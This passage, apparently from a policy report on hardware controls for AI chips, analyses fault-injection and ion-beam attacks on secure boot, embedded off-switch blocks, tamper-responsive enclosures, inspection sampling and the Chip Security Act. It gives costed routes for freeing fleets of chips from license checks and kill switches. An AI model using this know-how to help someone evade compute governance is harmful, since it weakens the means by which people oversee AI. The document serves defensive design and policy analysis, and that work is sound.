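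Circuit editing changes the chip permanently. An attacker could use a focused ion beam, which can remove or deposit material on a microscopic scale, to disconnect a check or fix its answer at "valid". O'Gara and colleagues note that newer chips have smaller features and more layers of wiring, which makes it harder for attackers to find a particular security circuit. It also makes it harder for defenders to find a hidden malicious circuit.

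The effect of a fault usually disappears at the next restart, unless the attacker attaches a small device that repeats the fault. An edit to the chip lasts through restarts, but a botched edit can ruin the chip.

### The Tegra X2 study

In 2021, researchers used voltage faults to break the secure boot of the Tegra X2, an NVIDIA chip that combines several processors and a small GPU. Tesla used the chip for Autopilot, and Mercedes-Benz used it for its infotainment system. The attack required physical access to the circuit board and used cheap, widely available equipment. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* reports that an automated search took about eight hours to produce the first successes. After that, the team could repeat the result in less than ten seconds, and usually in under two.

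The fault made the chip start a test program that accepts unsigned code, without affecting a signature check. NVIDIA had left this program on the chip and relied on fuses to disable it in finished products. By starting it, the researchers could run their own code with the highest privileges, copy the read-only boot code and extract keys that decrypt later boot stages. A governed chip should therefore have no test mode that accepts unsigned code, even one disabled by fuses.

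NVIDIA reproduced the experiments, confirmed that fault injection affects the X2 and earlier Tegra chips, and said that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. Firmware updates can't easily protect the affected chips already sold. The team also found most of the standard software defenses in leaked boot code for a revised version of the older Tegra X1, but not in the X2. Buyers therefore can't assume that a protection in one of a company's chips is also in the others.

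The Tegra X2 result doesn't show that an H100 would fail in the same way. The team didn't test a data-center GPU, the X2 dates from 2016, and NVIDIA says it added countermeasures against fault injection to its Turing and Ampere GPUs. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) notes that most, if not all, physical attacks on language-model systems so far were on ordinary systems-on-chip. But the lack of a public result against data-center GPUs is only weak evidence that they are resistant, because their owners have had little reason to attack them.

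### A microcontroller designed to resist faults

The RP2350 is a better test of countermeasures. Raspberry Pi released this inexpensive microcontroller, a small processor for embedded devices, in August 2024. It has detectors that halt the chip when they sense a voltage disturbance, and a redundancy coprocessor that adds random delays to make sensitive steps harder to time. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes a contest in which the company offered $10,000, later raised to $20,000, to anyone who could read a secret from a locked chip. Nobody succeeded in the first month. By the end of the year the contest had four valid entries, and a team the company had hired found another attack.

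Muench, Cullen and colleagues, in *Security through Transparency*, later presented five attacks that broke the chip's secure boot guarantees. The costs below come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025):

| Attack | Equipment and cost | Result | Defense for chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage fault affecting the fuse memory | Well under $1,000 | Exposed the secret | None |
| Voltage fault during a restart | Relatively inexpensive, after months of research | Ran unsigned code | Disable one restart feature |
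| Laser fault | Homemade system for under €1,000 | Ran unsigned firmware | None |
| Two electromagnetic faults | No figure given | Opened locked fuse memory | Disable firmware updates over USB |
| Ion-beam imaging | $400–600 an hour for several days per chip | Partly read the fuse memory | Store secrets in a form that the images don't reveal |

Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated how well its detectors worked, how much laser attacks cost, and how hard it is to inject several faults when their timing is uncertain. The laser and electromagnetic faults were so localized that they didn't trigger the detectors. The hired team also found that an attacker could measure the random delays from outside. NVIDIA can afford stronger protection for a $30,000 chip, but a list of countermeasures is poor evidence of security until outsiders have tried to defeat them for a reward.

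The hardware protection in Microsoft's Xbox One game console lasted much longer. According to TechSpot, it was first publicly broken in 2026, more than a decade after the console's release. The attack used two voltage faults in succession. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the search at roughly 100,000 to millions of restarts. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) says the researcher, Markus Gaasedelen, had to develop new tools to observe the hardware.

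An AI chip that resisted attack for a decade would be obsolete before anyone broke it, but an owner of ten thousand chips can shorten the search for a working attack by dividing it among them. If each attempt required a one-minute restart, a million attempts would take nearly two years on one chip but about a week on a hundred.

### Protecting a single check

Repeating a check helps because the attacker must then disturb every repetition. If a fault gets past one check once in a thousand attempts, it gets past two independent checks once in a million. At one attempt per second, the average wait rises from 17 minutes to 12 days. If the chip also took a minute to start, the wait would be almost two years, while an honest owner who restarts once a week would lose only a minute each time. Random timing would lengthen the attacker's wait only if the attacker can't measure the delays.

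Programmers can make the checking code more robust. They can represent "valid" and "invalid" as long numbers that differ in many places, so that a single flipped bit can't turn one into the other. They can also have the chip count completed steps and halt if one is missing. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* recommends combining such code with hardware defenses, because neither stops every fault. The paper also describes an NVIDIA patent for a detector in which circuits on one power supply monitor the voltage of another.

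False alarms from tamper detectors can also interrupt legitimate work. Petrie and Aarne report that Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 H100s, or about nine a day. One false alarm per chip per year would add about 44 interruptions a day. Designers could avoid most of these added interruptions by letting the detectors stop a chip only while it is starting or checking a license.

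Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors and acting on the majority answer, which would also catch an error in any one of them. But a single disturbance might affect all three if they shared a power supply. An attacker could also target the circuit that counts the votes, or the connection that carries the stop signal to the accelerator.

### The embedded off-switch

One hardware-security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that whenever researchers had obtained a hardware security module, they had broken its guarantees. That is probably too sweeping, since Petrie and Aarne mention certified devices that nobody has publicly broken. But it is a reason not to rely on one module to protect a whole chip.

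*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes thousands of security blocks, each of which checks its own licenses and controls a small part of the computation. For instance, a block might send data left if the first bit of the address is 0 and right if it is 1. An attacker therefore has no single "licensed" signal to fake.

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of each block. A compact ECDSA circuit has just under 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator might need 70 transistors. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

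Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget once designers add glitch detectors and protection against leaks through power consumption. But Petrie's main block has no secret to leak, so it needs the detectors but not most of the leak protection. Even if each block were ten times as large, 1,000 of them would take up only 0.5% of the chip.

To make editing risky, the layout puts the security transistors right beside the ones that do useful work, so a slightly misplaced cut could break the function the attacker wants to keep. Each block can also have several copies of its allowance counter, so that editing one isn't enough. Petrie adds that the features on current AI chips are smaller than most common ion-beam tools can resolve. To resist faults, blocks would make their checks at random times and reset their allowance if they detected a disturbance.

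Petrie argues that this design reverses the attacker's usual advantage. Normally an attacker needs to find only one weakness, but here they must defeat every block without damaging the chip. To illustrate, suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks and an attack defeats each one 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of defeating them all is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 0.004%. Someone who tried this on 10,000 chips would probably not free any of them. But a modest improvement in the attack changes the odds dramatically:

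| Chance of defeating one block | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks | 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The paper is inconsistent about how many blocks an attacker must defeat, referring to "every single" block in one place and "the majority" in another. The number required depends on where the blocks are, and their placement matters at least as much as how many there are. Suppose the chip has 100 computing cores with ten blocks each, and can keep working when some cores stop. If the attacker has a 99% chance of defeating each block, they free each core with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and the chip keeps about nine-tenths of its computing power. If the same 1,000 blocks were all in circuits that every core needs, such as the paths to memory, the attacker would have only a 0.004% chance of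 getting a working chip.

The off-switch had no working prototype in April 2026, according to its rating on Ansari's scale. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still described chips that require authorization as a proposal.

### Weaknesses that all the blocks share

The 0.004% figure assumes that defeating one block doesn't help with the next. But identical blocks share design flaws, so if a logic error makes one block accept a malformed license, every block on every chip will accept it. If all the blocks trust the same license key, anyone who steals it doesn't need to defeat any of them. The designers might also overlook a path through the chip that avoids the blocks, and an attacker could rewrite their workload to use only that path. Nearby blocks may share a power supply, so one disturbance could affect many of them.

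If an attacker has a 1% chance of finding a shared flaw, the chance of freeing a chip is at least 1%, more than 200 times the earlier figure, and the attack would probably work on the whole fleet. With about 460 blocks, the chance of defeating them one at a time is also 1%, so adding more blocks could at most halve the total risk. Beyond that point, designers would do better to look for shared flaws than to add blocks.

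Spreading the blocks across the chip makes that search harder. Petrie and Aarne warn that deep integration makes outside audits difficult. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. If a corrupt factory had put a backdoor in 1% of the chips, inspectors would need to examine about 300 for a 95% chance of including an altered one. At $30,000 per chip, the sample would cost $9 million, and the inspectors would still have to recognize the backdoor among 80 billion transistors.

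### Mixing different kinds of block

Petrie's answer to shared weaknesses is to put several kinds of block on the same chip:

| Kind of block | What it relies on | How an attacker might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Main design | Random nonces and public-key signatures | Bias the random numbers, or steal or compute the signing key |
| No random numbers | A permanent license counter and public-key signatures | Stop the counter from rising, or steal or compute the signing key |
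| No public-key cryptography | Random nonces and a secret AES key shared with the authority | Extract the key from the block |
| No cryptography | Random nonces and thousands of secret bits shared with the authority | Read the bits from the block, or learn enough from old licenses to guess the rest |

The paper also suggests using several public-key algorithms, some of them quantum-resistant, and giving the same design several physical layouts. A mathematical breakthrough or a quantum computer would not help an attacker against the block that uses no cryptography.

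However, two kinds of block hold a secret shared with the authority, and an attacker could try to extract it. Petrie would store these secrets in antifuses, the type of memory that the security company IOActive partly read on the RP2350. According to Raspberry Pi, IOActive's method can't yet tell two neighboring bits apart. IOActive has tested it on only one design, but it probably applies to all antifuse memories. Raspberry Pi suggests storing each bit as a pair, 01 or 10, which the current method can't distinguish. This would double the memory in the block without cryptography from 10,000 to 20,000 antifuses.

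Mixing helps only if each kind of block can stop the chip without the others. If three kinds each have an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all three do is one in a million. But mixing also makes honest owners more likely to lose the use of their chips. If each kind has a 1% chance of a defect that makes it reject valid licenses, there is a 3% chance that at least one kind will wrongly stop every chip of that model. The manufacturer couldn't repair the circuits after sale, so it would have to find such defects in testing. Mixing also doesn't help if the designers have overlooked a path around all the blocks.

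### The cost of freeing ten thousand chips

The following illustration compares the cost of fleet-wide and per-chip attacks for an owner of 10,000 chips, each worth $30,000. The first three attacks target chips with a single license check, and the last targets chips with 1,000 security blocks. The illustration prices ion-beam work at $500 an hour, the middle of Keysight's range. The implant is a small device that repeats a voltage fault at every start. Keysight says such devices typically cost under $100, and the illustration adds $400 for labor. The research costs, working times and success rates are invented.

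| Attack | Research | Work per chip | Success rate | Chips freed | Chips destroyed | Total cost, including destroyed chips | Value of freed chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware bug that a file can trigger (fleet-wide) | $20 million | Almost nothing | 100% | 10,000 | 0 | $20 million | $300 million |
| Voltage-fault implant | $10 million | $500 | 98% | 9,800 | 200 | $21 million | $294 million |
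| One ion-beam edit, 24 hours | $20 million | $12,000 | 80% | 8,000 | 2,000 | $200 million | $240 million |
| 1,000 ion-beam edits, one hour each | $20 million | $500,000 | 37% | about 3,700 | about 6,300 | $5.2 billion | $110 million |

For 10,000 chips, the implant costs about as much as the firmware bug, even though a technician has to attach it to every board. For a million chips, the bug would still cost $20 million, but implants would cost about $1.1 billion.

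Ansari's view that editing thousands of chips is economically implausible therefore depends on how many edits each chip needs. With one edit per chip, the owner in this example would still come out $40 million ahead. The work would occupy about 27 ion-beam machines for a year, which a state could probably arrange. With a thousand edits per chip, the work would occupy more than 1,100 machines for a year and cost about 47 times as much as the freed chips are worth. Even a state would do better to look for a shared flaw or steal the license key than to edit chips whose off-switch has well-placed blocks.

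Destroyed chips are a loss only if the owner could otherwise have used or sold them. If the authority has already refused to renew their licenses, the chips are nearly worthless to the owner, and a failed attempt wastes only the work. The single-edit attack would then cost $140 million instead of $200 million. The risk of ruining chips therefore deters a company with valid licenses more than a state that has lost them.

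A per-chip attack can also lead to a fleet-wide one, as happened with the Tegra X1 in Nintendo's Switch console. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* describes how researchers used voltage faults to copy the chip's protected boot code, then found a bug in it that let them run unsigned programs. The boot code was read-only, so neither NVIDIA nor Nintendo could fix the bug on consoles already sold. Raspberry Pi published the RP2350's boot code so that outsiders could look for such bugs early. All the winning attacks in its contest required physical access to the chip.

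## Enclosures that reveal tampering or disable the chip

An enclosure makes it harder for an attacker to reach the chip with the tools needed to attach a fault-injection implant or edit a circuit. A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the opening with sensors, and its circuits then erase secrets or disable the chip.

### Promises about the past and the future

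Suppose a government has agreed not to train models above a certain size, and its chips keep signed logs of their work. To trust those logs, inspectors need to know whether anyone has opened the chips since their last visit. Tamper evidence is enough for this. Inspectors who find a broken seal can't undo a forbidden training run, but they can tell the treaty partners about the cheating while there is still time to respond.

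A promise about future use is harder to secure. Seals do little once a government has expelled the inspectors, so the chips need a tamper response that disables them before anyone can remove their rules.

Tamper evidence is also easier to build, because it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI data centers would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that data centers could deploy them in 1 to 3 years.

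### Seals, meshes, radio waves and unclonable walls

The simplest protection is a seal that nobody can remove and replace without leaving a trace. Nuclear inspectors use such seals along with round-the-clock cameras. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data center's chips without detection. Repairs are a weak point because technicians have a legitimate reason to break seals, so Petrie and Aarne also call for maintenance rules that a cheater can't use as cover.

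A conductive mesh is a fine wire that winds back and forth through the enclosure's walls. A circuit measures the wire's resistance or capacitance. Cutting the wire changes its resistance, and a metal tool that slips past the wire without cutting it may still change the capacitance.

Radio sensing monitors the space inside the walls. One antenna sends a signal that reflects off everything in the enclosure, and a second records the result. A probe pushed through the wall changes the recorded signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes tests in which a robot inserted needles. The system detected needles less than a millimeter wide in an idealized enclosure, and it also detected probing during a 10-day test on a running server. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) reports that varying the radio paths with an adjustable reflective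 panel inside a computer made the system more sensitive and robust. Petrie and Aarne point out that the original prototype's tests used only metal probes, so a plastic or ceramic tool might be harder to detect.

The enclosure can also serve as a physically unclonable function. The chip derives a key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall, rather than from memory cells. If someone drills through the wall while the power is off, those properties change and the chip can't reconstruct the key at the next start. The enclosure therefore doesn't need a battery to protect a chip in storage.

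Petrie and Aarne describe two limits. The first is that deriving the key may take seconds, while stopping some attacks requires a response within milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the sensing circuit could switch to continuous monitoring once it has derived the key. The second limit is that losing the key stops the chip only if the key decrypts something the chip needs, such as its firmware. If every chip runs the same firmware, one employee who leaks a decrypted copy could make all the opened chips usable again. Encrypting each chip's own calibration settings instead would avoid that shared secret, but an attacker who knew the calibration procedure could work out new settings.

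### Erasing keys or destroying the chip

Erasing keys protects secrets and makes false reports harder. A chip without its device key can't sign anything, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send frequent "all OK" messages and that someone investigate any chip that stops sending them. But a chip that has lost its keys may still be able to multiply matrices, which is all an owner needs after openly breaking an agreement.

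Petrie and colleagues treat permanent disablement as an optional addition to key erasure. For promises about future use it is essential, unless the chip can't run without the erased keys. Dalrymple says that a device under physical attack "should fail bricked", meaning permanently useless. The main proposals differ in how early designers would have to plan for them:

| Method | How it disables the chip | Main limitation |
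|---|---|---|
| Voltage surge | Capacitors release a charge that damages critical circuits | The capacitors must stay charged when the owner cuts the power |
| Antifuses throughout the chip | Permanent new connections put the chip in a state in which it can't work | Designers must build them into the chip |
| Heat-producing film | A thin reactive layer destroys parts of the chip | Experimental |
| Erased calibration settings | The chip's connections to other components stop working | Anyone who recovers the settings can restore the chip |

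Dalrymple proposes burying the fuses between layers of a physical unclonable function, so that an attacker who dug down to disable them would destroy the key that decrypts the chip's memory.

Few tests on real accelerators have been published. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reports eight tests of small explosive charges on NVIDIA P100 chips. Four clearly destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The placement of the charge made a large difference, and each arrangement was tested only once, so the talk's claim of reliability seems premature. The work required permits and licensed specialists. The speaker left safe containment and connecting the charges to tamper sensors for later research. Even if both problems are solved, few data center operators are likely to want thousands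 of explosive devices near their technicians.

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, but they didn't intend it to meet their full security requirements. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) presents a module that slows or disables GPU computing when it receives an authenticated 64-byte message from a trusted monitor. To use it as a tamper response, designers would have to put the monitor, the module and the wire between them inside the enclosure, because otherwise the owner could cut the wire. O'Gara and colleagues note that nobody has extensively tested existing anti-tamper methods on high-performance AI chips. Much of the research concerns smart cards and small processors, which produce far less heat.

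### Batteries and false alarms

A battery inside the enclosure can keep the sensors running while the chip is unplugged, but the owner might wait for it to run down. The device should therefore erase its keys or disable itself while it still has enough charge. An honest owner who left chips in a warehouse for too long would then lose the use of them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest supplying power during shipment, as refrigerated trucks do to keep food cold.

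If a false alarm permanently disables a chip, the owner loses the hardware rather than just some time on a training run. If 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each average one false alarm per chip per century, the owner would lose about 100 chips a year, or $3 million. At one false alarm per chip per year, almost two-thirds of the chips would be disabled within 12 months.

Petrie and Aarne suggest using many sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker can't disable the system at a single point. This also multiplies the false alarms. If ten sensors each have one false alarm per thousand years, the chip has one per century. Requiring two sensors to agree would make false alarms much rarer, but an attacker would then need to disable only nine of the ten.

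A saboteur could also trigger the tamper response on purpose. Someone with a drill and a few hours in an honest owner's data center could destroy many chips without knowing how to bypass their tamper protection.

### Chip, board, rack or building

Designers can draw the protected boundary around one chip, a board, a rack or a whole building. A larger boundary is usually quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But one breach then gives the attacker more chips, as the following example shows for a breach that costs $1 million whatever the size of the enclosure:

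| Boundary | Chips inside | Breach cost per chip | Cooling | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | $1,000,000 | Heat must pass through a very thin wall, or coolant must enter | Replace the whole unit |
| Tray of circuit boards | 4 | $250,000 | Air or coolant must cross the wall | Replace the tray |
| Rack | 72 | About $14,000 | Large coolant pipes must cross the wall | Tolerate failures or open the rack |
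| Building | 10,000 | $100 | Ordinary cooling works | Ordinary repairs, under supervision |

The tray and rack match NVIDIA's NVL72 system, which has four GPUs in a tray and 72 in a rack. If each chip is worth $30,000, opening a rack would have to cost an attacker more than about $2.2 million to exceed the value of the chips inside.

Cooling is hardest when the enclosure wall is close to the chip. NVIDIA's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, so a wall between the chip and its cooling plate that adds a thermal resistance of just 0.01°C per watt can make the chip run 12°C hotter. A wall farther out has to let air or liquid through. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, and using radio sensing to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, the coolant near the chips could circulate in a sealed loop and pass its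 heat to a second loop at the wall.

Large sealed enclosures make repairs harder because someone has to break the seal to replace a failed part. In Meta's training run on 16,000 H100s, confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. At the hardware failure rate in that run, a 72-chip rack would have roughly ten interruptions a year, and a single chip would have one about every seven years. A few of the rack's interruptions will require someone to open it. The owner could install spare chips and leave the failed ones in place. Petrie and Aarne think this would be easier in the NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in the grid layout of Google's TPUs, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

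A small boundary also leaves more wiring outside, so the chip has to encrypt more of its traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's traffic to other GPUs would take about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting its memory traffic about 11%. Enclosing the memory with the processor therefore avoids most of this overhead. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, already encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

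The enclosure can be as large as a building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a system that keeps every AI chip in a monitored facility with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and power and network measurements. If doubts remain, the operator can cut the power to all the chips from a single point. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to prevent violations, but they leave aside questions of sovereignty. These matter a great deal, because a government that has expelled the inspectors also controls the power switch.

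The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks, controlled entrances and accelerators that protect models even under physical attack, all to prevent the theft of model weights. Operators who adopt it would build much of what a monitored facility needs, although the owner would still employ the guards.

### What FIPS 140 Level 4 shows

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys. Its highest rating, Level 4, requires a protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction and immediately erases unencrypted keys. The device must also withstand abnormal voltages and temperatures or shut down safely.

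In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices rated Level 4, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. IBM's are plug-in cards, but HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as a complete server, so Level 4 protection is possible for something larger than a card. IBM's 4769 and 4770 cards were rated under an older version of the standard, FIPS 140-2. According to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, all FIPS 140-2 certificates become historical on September 21, 2026, and US government buyers must then choose products certified under FIPS 140-3. This change doesn't mean anyone has broken the cards. Private Machines' newer ENFORCER R2 was awaiting review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R2* (2025).

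A Level 4 rating is limited evidence that a device will enforce usage rules, because the standard requires the device to erase keys but not to disable its processor. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), for the IBM 4770, also marks "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable. That category includes fault injection and measuring power consumption, so the certificate is no evidence that the card resists them.

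Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the four devices. Researchers extracted keys from an older IBM card, the 4758, by exploiting a flaw in its software commands, which left the enclosure intact. The makers publish little about the devices' physical defenses, and a state that defeated one would have good reason to keep it secret.

Petrie and Aarne judge that nation-states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. The case for using enclosures against a hostile state depends on that cost. Opening 10,000 enclosures that hold $300 million worth of chips would cost $10 million at $1,000 per device, but $1 billion at $100,000 per device.

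### How sampling makes a mediocre seal useful

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip, because a cheater who wants a large amount of computing power has to alter many of them. Suppose an owner has altered 5% of 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 60 at random. If an examination always reveals an alteration, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954,

or about 95%. If an examination reveals only half of the alterations, the chance falls to 78%, but the inspectors can restore it to 95% by examining about 120 chips. A larger sample can therefore make up for a poor seal, as long as the owner has altered enough chips:

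| Chance that an examination reveals an alteration | Sample needed if 5% of chips are altered | If 1% are altered | If 0.1% are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 300 | 2,600 |
| 50% | 120 | 590 | 5,200 |
| 20% | 300 | 1,480 | Impossible, even with all 10,000 |

These approximate sample sizes give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. Sampling works well for catching an owner who has altered hundreds of chips to escape a licensing scheme, but it is nearly useless against someone who needs to open only one chip to steal a model.

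Inspectors must choose the sample themselves from a complete list, and the owner must have no time to swap chips. Inspectors should treat missing chips as suspicious. If an owner reported all 500 altered chips as lost, about three would be missing from a typical sample of 60, which would be hard to explain as bad luck. Inspectors also need a more careful second test. If they wrongly suspect 1% of intact seals, a sample of 60 will produce at least one false alarm 45% of the time.

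The calculation assumes that inspectors miss alterations by chance. If a state has learned to open and replace one type of seal perfectly, examining all 10,000 chips will reveal nothing. Inspectors could reduce this risk by using several types of seal and assigning them to chips at random, so the state would have to master every type before it could safely open many chips.

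## What chipmakers and governments have adopted, and the dispute over misuse

As of December 2026, no company is publicly known to sell an AI accelerator that stops when a regulator declines to renew its license. Several of the parts that such a chip would need are in ordinary use:

| Function | Status in December 2026 | What an unwilling owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Standard on NVIDIA's data-center GPUs | Decline updates, but not load unsigned firmware |
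| Attestation | Available on the H100 and its successors | Never ask the chip for a report |
| Monitoring | NVIDIA announced a tool in December 2025 | Not install it |
| Location checks | NVIDIA announced a tool for some customers in November 2026, and Congress is considering a law | Disconnect the chip, which then fails the check |
| Licenses that a regulator can withhold | Proposal | – |
| Remote disablement | Proposal; NVIDIA says its GPUs don't have it | – |

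Ansari's April 2026 ratings also class the last two functions as needing more research.

### NVIDIA's monitoring tool and its November 2026 program

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centers and could also indicate what country the chips are in. NVIDIA confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). A smuggler would not install it, so it is more useful to an honest company that wants to notice when chips go missing.

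On November 30, 2026, the day before its chief executive began a series of hearings in Congress, NVIDIA announced stricter measures. They include requiring "neo-clouds", companies that rent out computing power, to use a special tool to verify the identity and location of the people using its advanced chips (Stepansky, 2026, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*). NVIDIA also said it would apply a US licensing rule to data centers anywhere in the world that supply computing power to restricted countries, including China.

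KPRC AM 950's *Nvidia Unveils New Security, Export Control Measures* (2026) instead describes a requirement that overseas clients use chip-tracking tools. The two requirements are not interchangeable, because a customer in Shanghai can rent a chip that has never left Malaysia, and a smuggled chip in Shanghai can have a customer who appears to be in Malaysia. Neither account mentions any way to stop a chip.

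### Smuggling and location checks

The main reason for tracking chips is smuggling into China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers brought in more than 450,000 advanced AI chips in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. At $30,000 each, they would be worth about $13.5 billion.

That number is very uncertain. Indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which give a minimum, but researchers have to guess how much smuggling went undetected. Jacob Feldgoise, whom Tavenner interviewed, points out that the estimate depends heavily on whether the hidden share is 50% or 90%. The true total would be twice the known amount at 50% and ten times the known amount at 90%.

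Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, compared five ways to find out where a chip is: in-person inspection, inspection by mail, inspection by video, inventory software, and electronic geolocation. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspection and one kind of geolocation, ping-based location verification, met all four criteria.

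In a ping-based location check, a trusted server sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it with its device key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives in 5 milliseconds must come from within 750 kilometers of the server. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

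The location check depends on the device key staying in the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it in a cheap computer near the server and ship the chip elsewhere. They would have to extract a separate key for each chip unless a firmware bug exposed the keys. A smuggler can also leave the chip offline. The check then gives no information about where the chip went, but investigators know which buyer to ask about it.

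The CSET team modeled the cost of pings and physical inspections in more than 10 million scenarios. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. The team still recommends inspections as a supplement, for instance to follow up a suspicious ping. Tavenner quotes Feldgoise as saying that pings have "serious limitations". He expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter.

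In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, questioned whether tracking is feasible, calling the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says that NVIDIA representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Newsroom America notes that NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm this. Foster has an interest in tracking being feasible, but CSET's assessment also suggests that it is.

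### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is a US bill against smuggling, first proposed in 2025. Lawmakers have since worked it into the annual defense bill. A detailed version from June 2026, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-center chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country such as China. Any of the following could qualify:

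- Periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be.
- Periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from a US-based company that keeps secure control of them or from another organization Commerce trusts. The bill calls these "attestations", but people make them, not chips.
- Ping-based location checks that use secure software or firmware.
- Any other method that, in Commerce's judgment, can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

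This version therefore does not require electronic location checks or the disabling of chips. Commerce could require pings for some countries or companies and accept audits or statements from others. Nothing in the text directs it to require a kill switch, geofencing (which makes a chip refuse to work outside a set area) or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The text does not prohibit Commerce from requiring these measures, and it leaves Commerce's powers under other laws unchanged.

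The timetable runs from the day the bill becomes law:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Commerce proposes regulations |
| 1 year | Commerce issues the final rule, and exported chips must have a mechanism |
| 2 years | Commerce completes its first assessment of stronger mechanisms, with further ones each year for three years |
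| Up to 2 years after an assessment | Commerce may require stronger mechanisms |

If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027, and stronger mechanisms could follow as late as the end of 2030. Commerce could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

The assessments would cover ways to prevent tampering and the expected cost of defeating each one "at-scale". This is the right cost to estimate because it determines whether removing the restrictions from a whole fleet of accelerators would be worth the money.

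The bill has become weaker over time. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise, compares the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 with the original from May 2025. The March version extended the deadline for the first mechanisms from 180 days to a year and no longer required Commerce to mandate stronger ones later. The June version loosened other terms, for example by saying that the final rule "may", rather than must, include a duty to report chips that fail their checks.

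Rehman also objects that the audits are "periodic" and need not be random. An owner who knows the date can bring in borrowed chips for the count. The objection is sound, though Commerce could fix the problem by requiring in its regulations that audits come at short notice.

### The defense bill in December 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defense bill on June 16, 2026, and the House passed its own on July 22. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The committee released the negotiated text on December 8 (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The bill was not yet law, but *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on it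 that week.

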